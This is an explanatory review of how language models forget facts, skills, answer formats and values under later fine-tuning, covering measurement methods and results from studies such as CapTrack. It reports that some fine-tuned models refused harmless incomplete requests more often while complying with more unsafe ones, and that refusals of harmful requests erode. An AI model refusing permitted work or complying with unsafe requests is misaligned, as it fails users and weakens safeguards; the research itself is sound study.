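# How quickly language models forget facts, skills, formats and values under later training

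## What is being compared, and how is forgetting measured?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Further training changes the same weights, and a model trained further on a company's legal documents, for instance, often gets worse at some things it did well before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in small neural networks in 1989, and researchers still call it catastrophic forgetting. In its broadest sense, forgetting is any loss, after later training, of something the model did before. The content may be erased from the weights, or it may be hidden, meaning that it is still in the weights but no longer appears in ordinary answers.

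Language models learn facts, skills, formats, and values, including refusals. Comparing how quickly they forget each kind requires a measure of how much was forgotten and a unit for the amount of later training, and there is no standard choice for either.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and picks up most of its facts and languages by doing so. Midtraining follows, on more specialised documents such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. The term is loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining.

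Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers. Preference optimization (called DPO here, after the most common algorithm) trains it on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on answers it produces itself, using a reward score for each.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the Allen Institute for AI's open model of that name was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents, before SFT, DPO and RL. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts its post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. SmolLM3, another open model, used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for midtraining and 37.5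 billion for post-training. Models learn facts mostly from the trillions of tokens before post-training, and refusals and answer style mostly during post-training. When a refusal disappears sooner than a fact, the cause may therefore be the kind of content, or it may be that the model learned the refusal later and from less data.

### Four kinds of content

| Kind | What it is | A test question | How forgetting shows |
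| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | A single piece of information about the world | What is the capital of Mongolia? | The model names another city |
| Skill | A procedure that works on new inputs | Solve 7x − 12 = 3x + 20. | It fails on equations of a type it used to solve |
| Format | How an answer is laid out and phrased | Name four African rivers in a numbered list, with no other text. | The rivers arrive in a chatty paragraph |
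| Refusal or other value | What the model declines, chooses or endorses | Write a script that breaks into a computer through a known security hole. | It writes the script |

Refusals are only one behaviour that reflects a model's values. A value is a stable priority that shows when considerations conflict, so a test for one might ask whether to tell a friend that her novel is dull. If a model put honesty before comfort until fine-tuning and now recommends praise, it has lost that priority, even though it answered the question both times.

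Benchmarks rarely test facts, skills, formats or values in isolation. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the usual test of arithmetic reasoning. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether the answers are right, whether the model is willing to answer a harmless question at all, and whether the answer comes in a prescribed machine-readable layout. A model could get every answer right and still fail the layout test on every problem.

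*CapTrack* is a set of tests built around this distinction. Its first group, CAN, covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, including recalling facts and reasoning. WILL covers what it does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how long its answers are, and how much it hedges. HOW covers how reliably it follows formatting instructions, uses tools and keeps to commitments over several turns. Format falls under both WILL and HOW, because a model may stop writing lists unprompted and still write one on request. Refusals fall under WILL alone, because the tests measure only whether a model declines a request, not whether it is able to. Comparing a fall in factual accuracy with a fall in refusals therefore means comparing a change in what a model can do with a change in what it does by default.

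Measuring ability instead of habit can reverse a result. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection. One method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The other asks the model which sentence is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, post-training lowered the score from 80.9% to 79.2% by the first method but raised it from 54.5% to 57.3% by the second.

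### The drop in average accuracy

The oldest and simplest measure of forgetting is the drop in a model's test score from before later training to after it. *InstructReplay* (2026) measures this drop on five benchmarks, which cover instructions about form, exam knowledge, mathematics, reasoning puzzles and programming. It counts any gain as zero and averages the declines. This average is convenient for ranking training methods but nearly useless for ranking kinds of content, because a model that loses 10 points on instructions about form and nothing elsewhere gets the same forgetting score, 2, as a model that loses 2 points on every benchmark.

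Even when benchmarks are reported separately, their different scales make losses hard to compare. Thede and colleagues express every change as a percentage of the starting score and sort the losses into bands: minor from 1% to 5%, moderate to 10%, major to 20%, and catastrophic beyond that. A fall from 80 to 77 is therefore minor and a fall from 20 to 17 is major, although both are three points. Guessing distorts the percentages further. On a test with four options, a model that drops from 30% to 25% has lost everything it had above chance, but its relative loss is only 17%.

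Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the drop in accuracy by the model's initial accuracy above chance. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on English grammar fell by 3.0 points from 99.2%, and accuracy on Hebrew grammar fell by 7.9 points from 92.2%. By this measure, the model kept 93.9% of its above-chance accuracy in English and 81.2% in Hebrew.

Refusals are difficult to measure because there is no answer key, so a person or a program has to judge each reply. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some models also answered the unsafe requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's automatic classifier of safe and unsafe text, labelled many of these meaningless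 replies unsafe, so a loss of format was counted as a loss of safety. Even for models trained on ordinary instructions, whose replies stayed mostly readable, the harmfulness rate from Llama Guard and the compliance rate from a second automatic judge did not agree.

### Counting answers one by one

If a model loses 100 facts and gains 100 others, its average accuracy stays the same, so the average can hide forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that one fact is no substitute for another, so they compare the model's answers to each test question before and after training. They measure forgetting as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) instead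 divides by the number of questions the model got right at the start.

The same two models and the same test can give different figures for forgetting, depending on how it is calculated. Chen and Jumelet compared Gemma 4 31B before and after post-training on 121,305 sentence pairs. After post-training, the model got 14.5% of the pairs wrong that it had previously got right, and 2.9% right that it had previously got wrong, so accuracy fell by 11.6 points. As a share of the pairs it originally got right, the loss was 15.6%. If every language counts equally, accuracy fell by 9.5 points. Dividing the loss in each language by above-chance accuracy and then averaging across languages gives 30.9%.

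Multiple-choice tests add luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either has the answer or picks at random among *k* options. Guesses go wrong in a share (*k* − 1)/*k* of cases, and these wrong guesses make up all the errors. If accuracy is *a*, the share of questions that the model gets right by luck is therefore (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). An answer turns from right to wrong by chance when a lucky guess before training meets an error afterwards. If the two events are independent, the expected share is

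chance forgetting = (1 − *a* before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a* after)

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the raw count and set any negative result to zero.

If each question has four options, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10%. Before training the model missed 20% of the questions, so it got about a third as many, 6.7%, right by luck. After training it misses 30%. Multiplying 6.7% by 30% gives 2% as the share of questions lost through guessing, which leaves 8% as forgetting. (The paper's own illustration gives about 6% for this fall in accuracy, which its printed formula does not produce.) Under the same assumptions, the model knew the answers to only 73.3% of the questions before training, so it could not have forgotten more than that.

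The 2% is rough because it depends on the assumption that questions the model guessed correctly before are no more likely than the others to go wrong later. If the model still doesn't know the answers and guesses again at random, it will miss three in four of those questions, and luck will explain 5 of the 10 points, but if it repeats its old guesses, luck will explain none of them.

Guessing also causes the opposite error. It hides some forgetting, because a model that has lost a fact still guesses the right answer one time in four. Subtracting lucky flips does not fix this, but correcting the two accuracies for guessing does. Real knowledge then falls from 73.3% to 60%, a loss of 13.3 points. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) corrects its scores this way, which enlarges every difference by a factor of *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number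 of answer options, and its conclusions held for all 30 fine-tuned runs. But the same 10-point fall can become 8 or 13 points depending on the correction. When two kinds of content differ by only a few points on tests with different numbers of options, which one appears to be forgotten more may depend on how guessing is handled.

The item count also does not show why an answer turned wrong. Harmon and colleagues note that their figure can include knowledge that the model still has but the prompt no longer brings out.

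### Distance from the original model

Another approach measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, without using correct answers. Kalajdzievski (2024) made an early case for it in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. The measure is the ordinary training loss, except that the target is the token the old model predicts instead of the token that comes next in the text. The less probability the new model gives to the old model's predictions, the higher the loss.

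The argument for this rests partly on one example. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat, a 2023 Meta model, on 6,400 instructions with answers and tested it on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions. Newly correct answers had offset most of the newly wrong ones in the accuracy score.

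That third is only an upper limit on how many answers changed, and it overstates the forgetting because some answers went from one wrong option to another. Given the two accuracies, between 2% and 17% of all answers could have gone from right to wrong. A distance measure counts every change as a loss, even when it corrects one of the old model's mistakes.

In the main experiment, Kalajdzievski trained the same model on either the instructions or 100 news articles from September 2023, for 260 update steps of 32 examples each. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, with six matrix sizes tested. The distance, measured on Wikipedia text, grew as a shifted power law in the number of update steps and the number of trained parameters. The shift makes the curve start above zero, because even the untouched model does not give its own predictions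 a probability of 1. With the fitted constants, each step adds less distance than the one before, so average forgetting per step is higher in a short run than in a long one, even for the same model and data. The fit explained 96% of the variance for the instructions and 98% for the news. It covers only steps 50 to 260, so extending it to thousands of steps is a guess.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) later found a similar curve for the loss on pretraining text. It models the loss after fine-tuning as the loss before fine-tuning plus a term that grows as a power of the number of fine-tuning tokens and shrinks with model size.

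Kalajdzievski also read the models' replies to 50 harmful instructions. The original model refused 32 of them, the model trained on news refused 24, and the model trained on instructions refused 16. Neither trained model refused an instruction that the original had not, so they lost 25% and 50% of the original refusals. ARC accuracy, by contrast, fell substantially after training on news and hardly at all after training on instructions. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that any single number for how much a training run makes a model forget can mislead.

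*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) predicts forgetting from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is computed only on the new task, so the prediction doesn't require the old tasks. It explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in language models. Other groups got weaker results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderate on one dataset and often negative on another, with only six data points per model-task pair.

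Theory gives some reason to expect only a loose link between KL divergence and changes in score. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average change in a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the average of √(2 × KL divergence). If the divergence is 0.02 on every prompt, the average score could therefore change by anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points. The bound also uses the divergence on the test prompts, which measurements on the new task do not provide.

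### Why the rates have no common unit

Even if all these measures were perfect, a fall in refusals would be hard to compare with a fall in factual accuracy, because a test records whether an answer has crossed a threshold but gives little indication of how much it had to change to do so.

The main measure of forgetting is the margin. For a fact, Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, define it as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero. Equivalently, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), forgetting happens when training shifts the model towards a rival answer by more than the margin. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin for refusals, the log-likelihood of a refusal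 minus that of a helpful answer.

With only two possible answers, the margin is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Imagine a refusal with a margin of 1 and a fact with a margin of 6, and let fine-tuning lower both by 2:

| | Margin before | Probability before | Margin after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
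| Refusal | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Fact | 6 | 99.8% | 4 | 98.2% |

The refusal loses 46 points and the fact less than 2, even though the training moved both by the same amount. If the test takes the model's most likely answer, the refusal appears lost and the fact unchanged. If their margins had been swapped, the fact would have looked fragile and the refusal robust.

The numbers are invented but plausible. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how likely five models were to open their reply with a refusal. Before harmful fine-tuning, the probability was between 0.52 and 0.92, or log-odds of about 0.1 to 2.4. In Chen and Jumelet's grammar test, the median margin of Gemma 4 31B was 5.0 for the pairs it later lost and 8.0 for those it kept. The comparison suggests that refusals may have smaller margins than other content, but it cannot establish this in general because the models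 and the kinds of probability differ.

Margins only partly explain which answers are lost. Among sentence pairs with equal margins, Chen and Jumelet found that the odds of a loss were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the languages with the least web text than in those with the most. Fine-tuning also shifts some answers much more than others, contrary to the assumption of equal shifts. Su and Zhang predicted small changes in margins almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but failed to predict which facts would disappear from the model's answers over a whole run.

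The amount of later training, like the amount of forgetting, has no standard unit. Papers count examples, tokens or update steps, and an example may be one line or several pages. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that step counts can mislead even when the data are identical. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their own output, but they could still interpret the rules in a given text for orders of magnitude more steps.

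The loss of a behaviour and the loss of its internal representation depend differently on the learning rate, the size of each update. The time until the behaviour fades is proportional to 1 over the learning rate, as for a steady push in one direction. The time until the representation decays is proportional to 1 over the square of the learning rate, as for a random walk. If, at some learning rate, the behaviour fades after 1,000 steps and the representation decays after 100,000, halving the learning rate raises these times to 2,000 and 400,000 steps, and the ratio between them from 100 to 200. The relative speed of the two losses can therefore only be given for a particular learning rate.

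The cleanest comparisons test several kinds of content in the same model, before and after the same training run, so that data, step count and learning rate are the same for all of them. The kinds of content may still differ in margin. A ranking of how quickly they are forgotten is more reliable if it holds under different measures.

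## What does a fine-tuned model lose most when everything is tested at once?

In the broadest test to date, fine-tuning changed how models write much more than what they know. Thede and colleagues applied CapTrack to seven models: Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. All seven had already gone through post-training, so they had learned assistant habits and refusals that fine-tuning could erase.

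The researchers trained each model on legal data and, in separate runs, on medical data. The SFT set held 60,000 examples, half from the field and half from general chat, code, reasoning and news. The DPO set held 126,000 pairs, 40% of them from the field. Each run made one pass through its data.

The table shows changes relative to the original model's score, averaged over the sizes in each family. All rows are for SFT on legal data except the last, which is for DPO. Where the paper's discussion gives no percentage, the table uses a word instead.

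| Kind of content | What the tests measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and skills mixed | Exam questions, facts, mathematics, code | stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Skill | Reasoning | stable | −8.2% | loss |
| Skill | Answering in other languages | loss | up to −29.4% | stable |
| Format by default | Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Format by default | Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
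| Default scope | Share of the key points covered | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Default willingness | Responding to incomplete tasks | stable | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Format on request | Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Format on request | Machine-readable layout | minor loss | −9.2% | minor loss |
| Consistency | Keeping to earlier instructions over several turns | mild loss | −16.6% | −10.2% |
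| Refusal (after DPO) | Declining unsafe requests | −1.1% | −7.1% | little change |

Apart from Gemma's reluctance to respond to incomplete tasks, the biggest falls were in length and layout. Answers had fewer and shorter sentences, and their lengths became more uniform. Thede and colleagues point out that this may be an advantage in fields that favour shorter, more uniform answers. But the answers from Llama and Gemma also lost some substance, covering fewer of the points in the reference answers.

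The models retained formatting better when the user asked for it. Gemma used 46.5% less formatting unprompted, but its instruction-following score fell by only 2.9%. Even Llama, which lost more, followed simple constraints on punctuation, capital letters or language almost as well as before. The models also still cited sources in the right form, but they more often cited the wrong ones, and the overall citation score fell by 4.6% to 8.2% in all three families.

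Of the abilities tested, multilingual performance fell most. An ordinary check could easily miss this. For example, after training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard exam benchmark and 0.7% higher on a standard test of following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

Qwen otherwise changed much less than the other two families. Thede and colleagues suspect that differences in earlier training data explain this, but the companies do not fully disclose that data. Part of the gap may come from measuring change as a percentage of the starting score, which makes strong models look more stable. Model size had no consistent effect on how much a model changed.

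### Losses of "knowledge" that are mostly something else

Gemma's 11.3% fall in parametric knowledge, shown in the first row of the table, is better evidence that skills erode than that facts do. Four of the six benchmarks in this CapTrack score test mathematics or programming. Only one, PopQA, consists of plain questions about facts, and the other, MMLU-Pro, is a broad set of exam questions that also call for reasoning. Thede and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to mathematics and code. If all six benchmarks count equally and the two knowledge tests did not change, the other four must have fallen by about 17% on average, though the real split may be less extreme.

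Harmon and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They made almost 30 comparisons of publicly released models on 12 benchmarks, counting correct answers lost after training and adjusting for guessing. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Instruction tuning of pretrained models mostly caused low to moderate forgetting. The largest losses were in the Culture and Knowledge categories, and there were large gains in mathematics. Reasoning training of pretrained models gave a similar pattern, with larger gains in mathematics and logic.

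The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the pattern clearly. The middle columns are from Harmon and colleagues. The last column divides the losses by their estimate of the pretrained model's true knowledge.

| Category | Lost, % of all questions | Gained, % of all questions | Lost, % of what the model knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 34 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 26 |
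| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 26 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 24 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | 11 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13 |

The two categories at the top are less about facts than you might expect from their names. Culture has only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films. Knowledge includes general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Most of the exam questions on history, law, geography, medicine and biology are under liberal arts or science and technology, where the model lost relatively little. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests partly by how similar their patterns of forgetting were. A category made up of tasks with high forgetting will show high forgetting, so the spike in Culture is weak evidence of how much cultural knowledge the model loses in general.

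Mathematics also ranks differently in the last column. As a share of all questions, Llama lost about as much in mathematics as in liberal arts. But the pretrained model knew far less mathematics, and it lost 24% of what it knew, against 12% in liberal arts. Qwen 2.5 7B showed no such difference, losing 9% of what it knew in both. The data for these two models do not support the idea that facts are forgotten first and skills last.

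A model can lose more facts when the later training is a large amount of pretraining on a narrow subject. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math 7B by further training a pretrained model on a large collection of mathematical text. It lost 20.0% of all questions in liberal arts and 14.4% in science and technology, but only 7.5% in mathematics. The corresponding Qwen2.5-Coder model, which Alibaba trained further on code, lost 7.0% in liberal arts and 5.9% in science and technology, so training on a narrow subject does not always have this effect.

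### Refusals: a mild loss with several possible explanations

The last row of the CapTrack table shows that after DPO on legal data, refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 1.1% in Qwen and 7.1% in Llama. The test has 200 requests, so the change in Qwen amounts to about two of them. These small drops are surprising because other experiments have undone refusals with a handful of examples.

Thede and colleagues discuss unsafe requests in terms of DPO and quote no percentage for SFT, the method that caused the most forgetting overall, so these figures do not show that refusals survive ordinary SFT. Reporting the loss as a relative fall in refusals also makes it look small. If a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests at the start, a relative fall of 7.1% takes it to 74.3%. Its harmful-compliance rate then rises from 20% to 25.7%, an increase of more than a quarter.

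Replay, the mixing of general examples into the training data, is a weak explanation for why the loss was mild. General examples made up half of the SFT set and 60% of the DPO set, which could have preserved the model's old habits. But the paper's description of these examples mentions no refusals of harmful requests. When the researchers removed the general examples, the results were mixed, and in several cases default behaviour had changed more with replay than without it.

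The preference pairs are a more likely explanation. In the medical set, annotators had judged answers partly on safety and appropriateness, and the legal set also favoured appropriate answers. Rewarding careful professional advice could protect refusals even if the training data contains no dangerous requests. The researchers also tried replacing the legal data with samples of the same size from Tulu 3, a general post-training collection. Averaged over models and methods, refusals of unsafe requests declined more with the general data. This fits the explanation, but Tulu 3 differs from the legal data in many other ways.

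The learning rates were also low, peaking at 0.000001 for SFT and a fifth of that for DPO. DPO compares the model throughout training with a frozen copy of the original, which limits how much the model changes. The low learning rate and this comparison are probably the main reasons DPO caused only mild loss, though no experiment in the paper separates their effects from that of the data.

At the same time, some models began to refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers took long texts that ended in a question and cut off the last 100 tokens, including the question. A good assistant would point out that something was missing. After SFT, the score for responding fell by 17.5% in Llama and 54.9% in Gemma, mainly in the small and medium models, because they increasingly refused outright. A model can thus refuse more incomplete requests while carrying out more unsafe ones, so its total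 number of refusals could stay the same even as it becomes worse at deciding when to refuse.

Harmon and colleagues tested a related kind of knowledge with a category called Safety/Truth, which consists of multiple-choice questions on morality, law, business ethics, common falsehoods and safety. Some heavily trained models lost about as much in this category as they did elsewhere. Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, for example, lost 28% of its earlier knowledge both in this category and overall. These results suggest that the ability to recognise the right answer to an ethical question erodes at about the usual rate. The tests don't measure whether a model acts on that answer or declines requests.

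### Method and strength of training

SFT caused much more forgetting than preference training. Different datasets could have explained this in the main runs, so Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Average forgetting was about 2.5% under DPO and up to about 12.7% under SFT.

The SFT models did not make up for this by learning more law. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, DPO did better than SFT for five of the seven models in the main runs. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 15.4% with DPO and by 9.6% with SFT. In medicine, SFT sometimes produced large gains on classification tasks, but an automatic judge usually preferred the original model's answers to patients' questions. The SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B won only 8.9% of these comparisons, while the DPO version won 88.5%, as expected after training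 on this kind of preference.

Applying DPO after SFT reversed some of the losses from SFT. In Llama, the loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage of key points went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. This quick recovery suggests that SFT had hidden the behaviour rather than erased it. But the DPO data could also have taught a substitute, such as longer answers that happen to include more points, and Thede and colleagues do not settle which happened.

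They also ran a preliminary test of GRPO, an RL algorithm, on three medium-sized models with about 41,000 legal examples. Average forgetting was about 4%, close to the figure for DPO. Abilities and default behaviour changed little, but Llama became noticeably worse at following instructions and producing the required layout. Longer training may do more damage. Phan, Yang and colleagues report in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that publicly available reasoning models had lost some core capabilities, including perception, and warn that prolonged RL can cause such losses when nothing keeps the model close to its earlier state.

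Harmon and colleagues saw no comparable gap between SFT and RL, and found the two similar enough to report together. But their models came from different developers and differed in data and training length, which could easily have masked a difference between the methods. The matched runs in CapTrack are stronger evidence, at least for SFT against DPO.

Two common remedies, LoRA and model merging, reduced forgetting only by reducing learning. With LoRA, larger added matrices improved legal performance but increased forgetting, as did raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001. Model merging combines the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. As Thede and colleagues increased the original model's share of the mixture, forgetting fell almost uniformly across capabilities, and the gains in law shrank too. Merging in effect weakens the change made by fine-tuning, so this result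 suggests that the order of losses in the table also holds at other strengths of training.

Merging was less predictable for Harmon and colleagues. One combination brought a small overall gain, but mixing even a little of the pretrained model into Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made it worse, and a merged version of the reasoning model OpenThinker3 often repeated words without answering. They suspect their pairs of models had drifted too far apart for averaging the weights to work.

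### An early study in which knowledge fell to chance

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained nine models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks, one after another: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on exam knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the average percentage drop from the starting score over the five stages.

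Reading comprehension fell most in six of the study's nine models, although the study is sometimes remembered for showing that knowledge goes first. BLOOMZ 7.1B, the largest of the six, lost 26.8% in reading comprehension, 18.4% in exam knowledge and 13.6% in reasoning. Knowledge fell most in the other three: BLOOM 7.1B, the first LLaMA 7B and Alpaca 7B, which is LLaMA after general instruction tuning. Reasoning fell least in all nine.

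These percentages are not corrected for guessing, and correcting them changes the order. The exam questions mostly have four options, so chance is 25%. BLOOMZ 7.1B fell from 33.1% to 25.6%, losing 92% of its margin above chance. On reading comprehension, also with four options, it fell from 48.8% to 33.1%, losing 66% of the margin. After the same correction, all nine models lost a larger share of their margin on knowledge than on reading comprehension. The popular version of the result is therefore more accurate than the uncorrected figures, at least for these two kinds of content. The reasoning tests have different numbers of options, so the overall averages can't be corrected in the same way.

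But models that start so close to chance have little knowledge to lose. BLOOMZ 1.1B started only 2.2 points above chance. This also explains the study's surprising finding that larger models forgot more. As Luo and colleagues note, the larger models started higher and ended at nearly the same level as the smaller ones.

Luo and colleagues included one measure related to values, a test of whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more probable than matching sentences that contradict the stereotype. In BLOOMZ 7.1B, the preference for stereotypes fell from 65.8% to 60.6%, where 50% would mean no preference. They describe this as a reduction in bias, but it could equally be another case of forgetting, because a model that loses all kinds of associations will also lose prejudiced ones.

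Earlier instruction tuning seemed to protect the models. Knowledge fell by 34.6% in LLaMA but by 18.1% in Alpaca, the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. Replay, which meant mixing in 10,000 general instructions, also helped. LLaMA's score on the humanities section of the exam fell from 34.7% to 26.8% without replay, but only to 30% with it.

### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from category names and denominators, and some from where training started. Harmon and colleagues measured instruction tuning from the pretrained model onwards, when a model learns to work through mathematics problems on request. Llama 3.1 8B gained far more in mathematics than it lost. Thede and colleagues started with the finished assistant, and further SFT reduced its mathematical ability. Mathematics can therefore be among the biggest gains in one stage of training and among the biggest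 losses in the next.

The new data also determine which behaviours training changes directly. Every SFT example, whatever its subject, teaches the model how long an answer should be and how it should look. The medical set, for instance, included flashcards and classification tasks. But a model can learn law without seeing any example that contradicts a fact about Mongolia. We would therefore expect large changes in style after SFT even if style and facts were equally easy to overwrite, so CapTrack cannot show that style is inherently more fragile.

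The two studies differed greatly in training strength. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times the peak rate in CapTrack's SFT runs, and trained on five tasks in turn, going through each task's data three times. Their models were also older and much weaker. Under these conditions, scores on knowledge exams can fall to chance, whereas gentler training mainly changes the length and layout of answers. The two results could be different stages of the same process, but neither study followed one model through both.

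Some differences come from how the researchers scored the answers. Harmon and colleagues asked for a letter on the last line, but some models trained heavily on code gave a number instead or put the answer inside a Python program. An automatic scorer can mark such answers wrong. This may also explain why OpenMath2 8B lost more than half of what its starting model had known in the mathematics category, even though its developers had trained it on mathematics.

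There may be no single ranking of what models lose most. Thede and colleagues compared changes in capabilities across all their models and training runs. The median correlation between changes in two capabilities was 0.21, and only 5% of pairs were highly correlated. Answer length, the use of formatting and consistency over several turns tended to change together. For most pairs, though, a large loss in one capability was a poor predictor of the loss in the other.

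## How long do facts last?

A fact that appeared many times in pretraining can survive billions of tokens of further training, while one newly learned in a short fine-tuning run may vanish from the model's answers after ten more runs of the same kind. Researchers test old facts by training an existing model further and checking whether it can still recall them. To test new facts, they invent them, so that they know exactly when and how the model learned them. Comparisons of released models, including the one in which Harmon and colleagues found large losses in culture and knowledge, can rarely separate well-established facts from newly learned ones, because outsiders seldom know how often a fact appeared in training.

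### Old facts under further pretraining

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used educational web pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original data ended. The main runs used 6 billion tokens of this new text. Every model's average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

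Only five of the thirteen tests depend heavily on facts. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and SciQ, OpenBookQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC cover school science. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the other seven test common sense, language or arithmetic. In OLMo 2 7B, MMLU and SciQ each fell by 0.01, while the other three science scores rose slightly or stayed level. Scores fell more on common-sense questions (0.06) and arithmetic (0.04), though a gain of 0.05 on BoolQ partly offset these losses. Gemma 3 1B adds little evidence about facts, because its MMLU score started at 0.26, close to chance.

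The researchers also asked about news events from before the cutoff. The average score across the six models rose by 0.027, but between 8.5% and 13.1% of the answers to true/false questions went from right to wrong. Chance could account for most of these changes. Harmon and colleagues' chance-forgetting formula, applied to the accuracies that Öncel and colleagues list, predicts that about 15% of Gemma's answers would go from right to wrong by chance, more than the 13.1% observed. For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored highest, chance would explain about 7 of the 8.5 percentage points.

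The scores probably stayed stable mainly because the new training data repeated much of the old. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier crawl. Öncel and colleagues consider this realistic, since anyone who updates a model on fresh web text gets the same overlap. The stability also held over repeated updates. After three rounds of training, each on half a year of pages, Llama 3.2 3B's score on older news had gone from 0.536 to 0.535. These experiments show that facts last when later training keeps repeating many of them, but not how long they would last without that repetition.

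Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, removed the overlap. They invented 120,000 people with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer each, trained small models on five sixths of them, and then trained on the remaining sixth alone. The models learned the new people quickly and forgot the old ones almost completely. The researchers explain this with a one-layer model that stores how strongly each token, such as a surname, supports each possible answer. Training pulls these strengths towards values that fit the current data, wherever they started. If a share α of the data is new, the target becomes

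target = (1 − α) × answer frequencies in the old data + α × answer frequencies in the new data

Without replay, α is 1 and the old facts drop out of the target. A common remedy penalises changes to weights that were important for the old data. In the experiments, this slowed forgetting but did not change how much was eventually forgotten. Replay reduced the amount eventually forgotten, and even 10% of old data preserved a substantial amount of the old facts.

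Wang and colleagues also trained two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, accuracy on the non-legal parts of MMLU ended at 22.5% and 23.6%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. With replay text that the models had generated themselves, it ended at 40.2% and 42.5%. The low scores without replay are poor evidence that the facts had gone, although they look like the opposite of the result from Öncel and colleagues. The models without replay also scored about 24% on the law questions, the subject they had just been trained on, so they had probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

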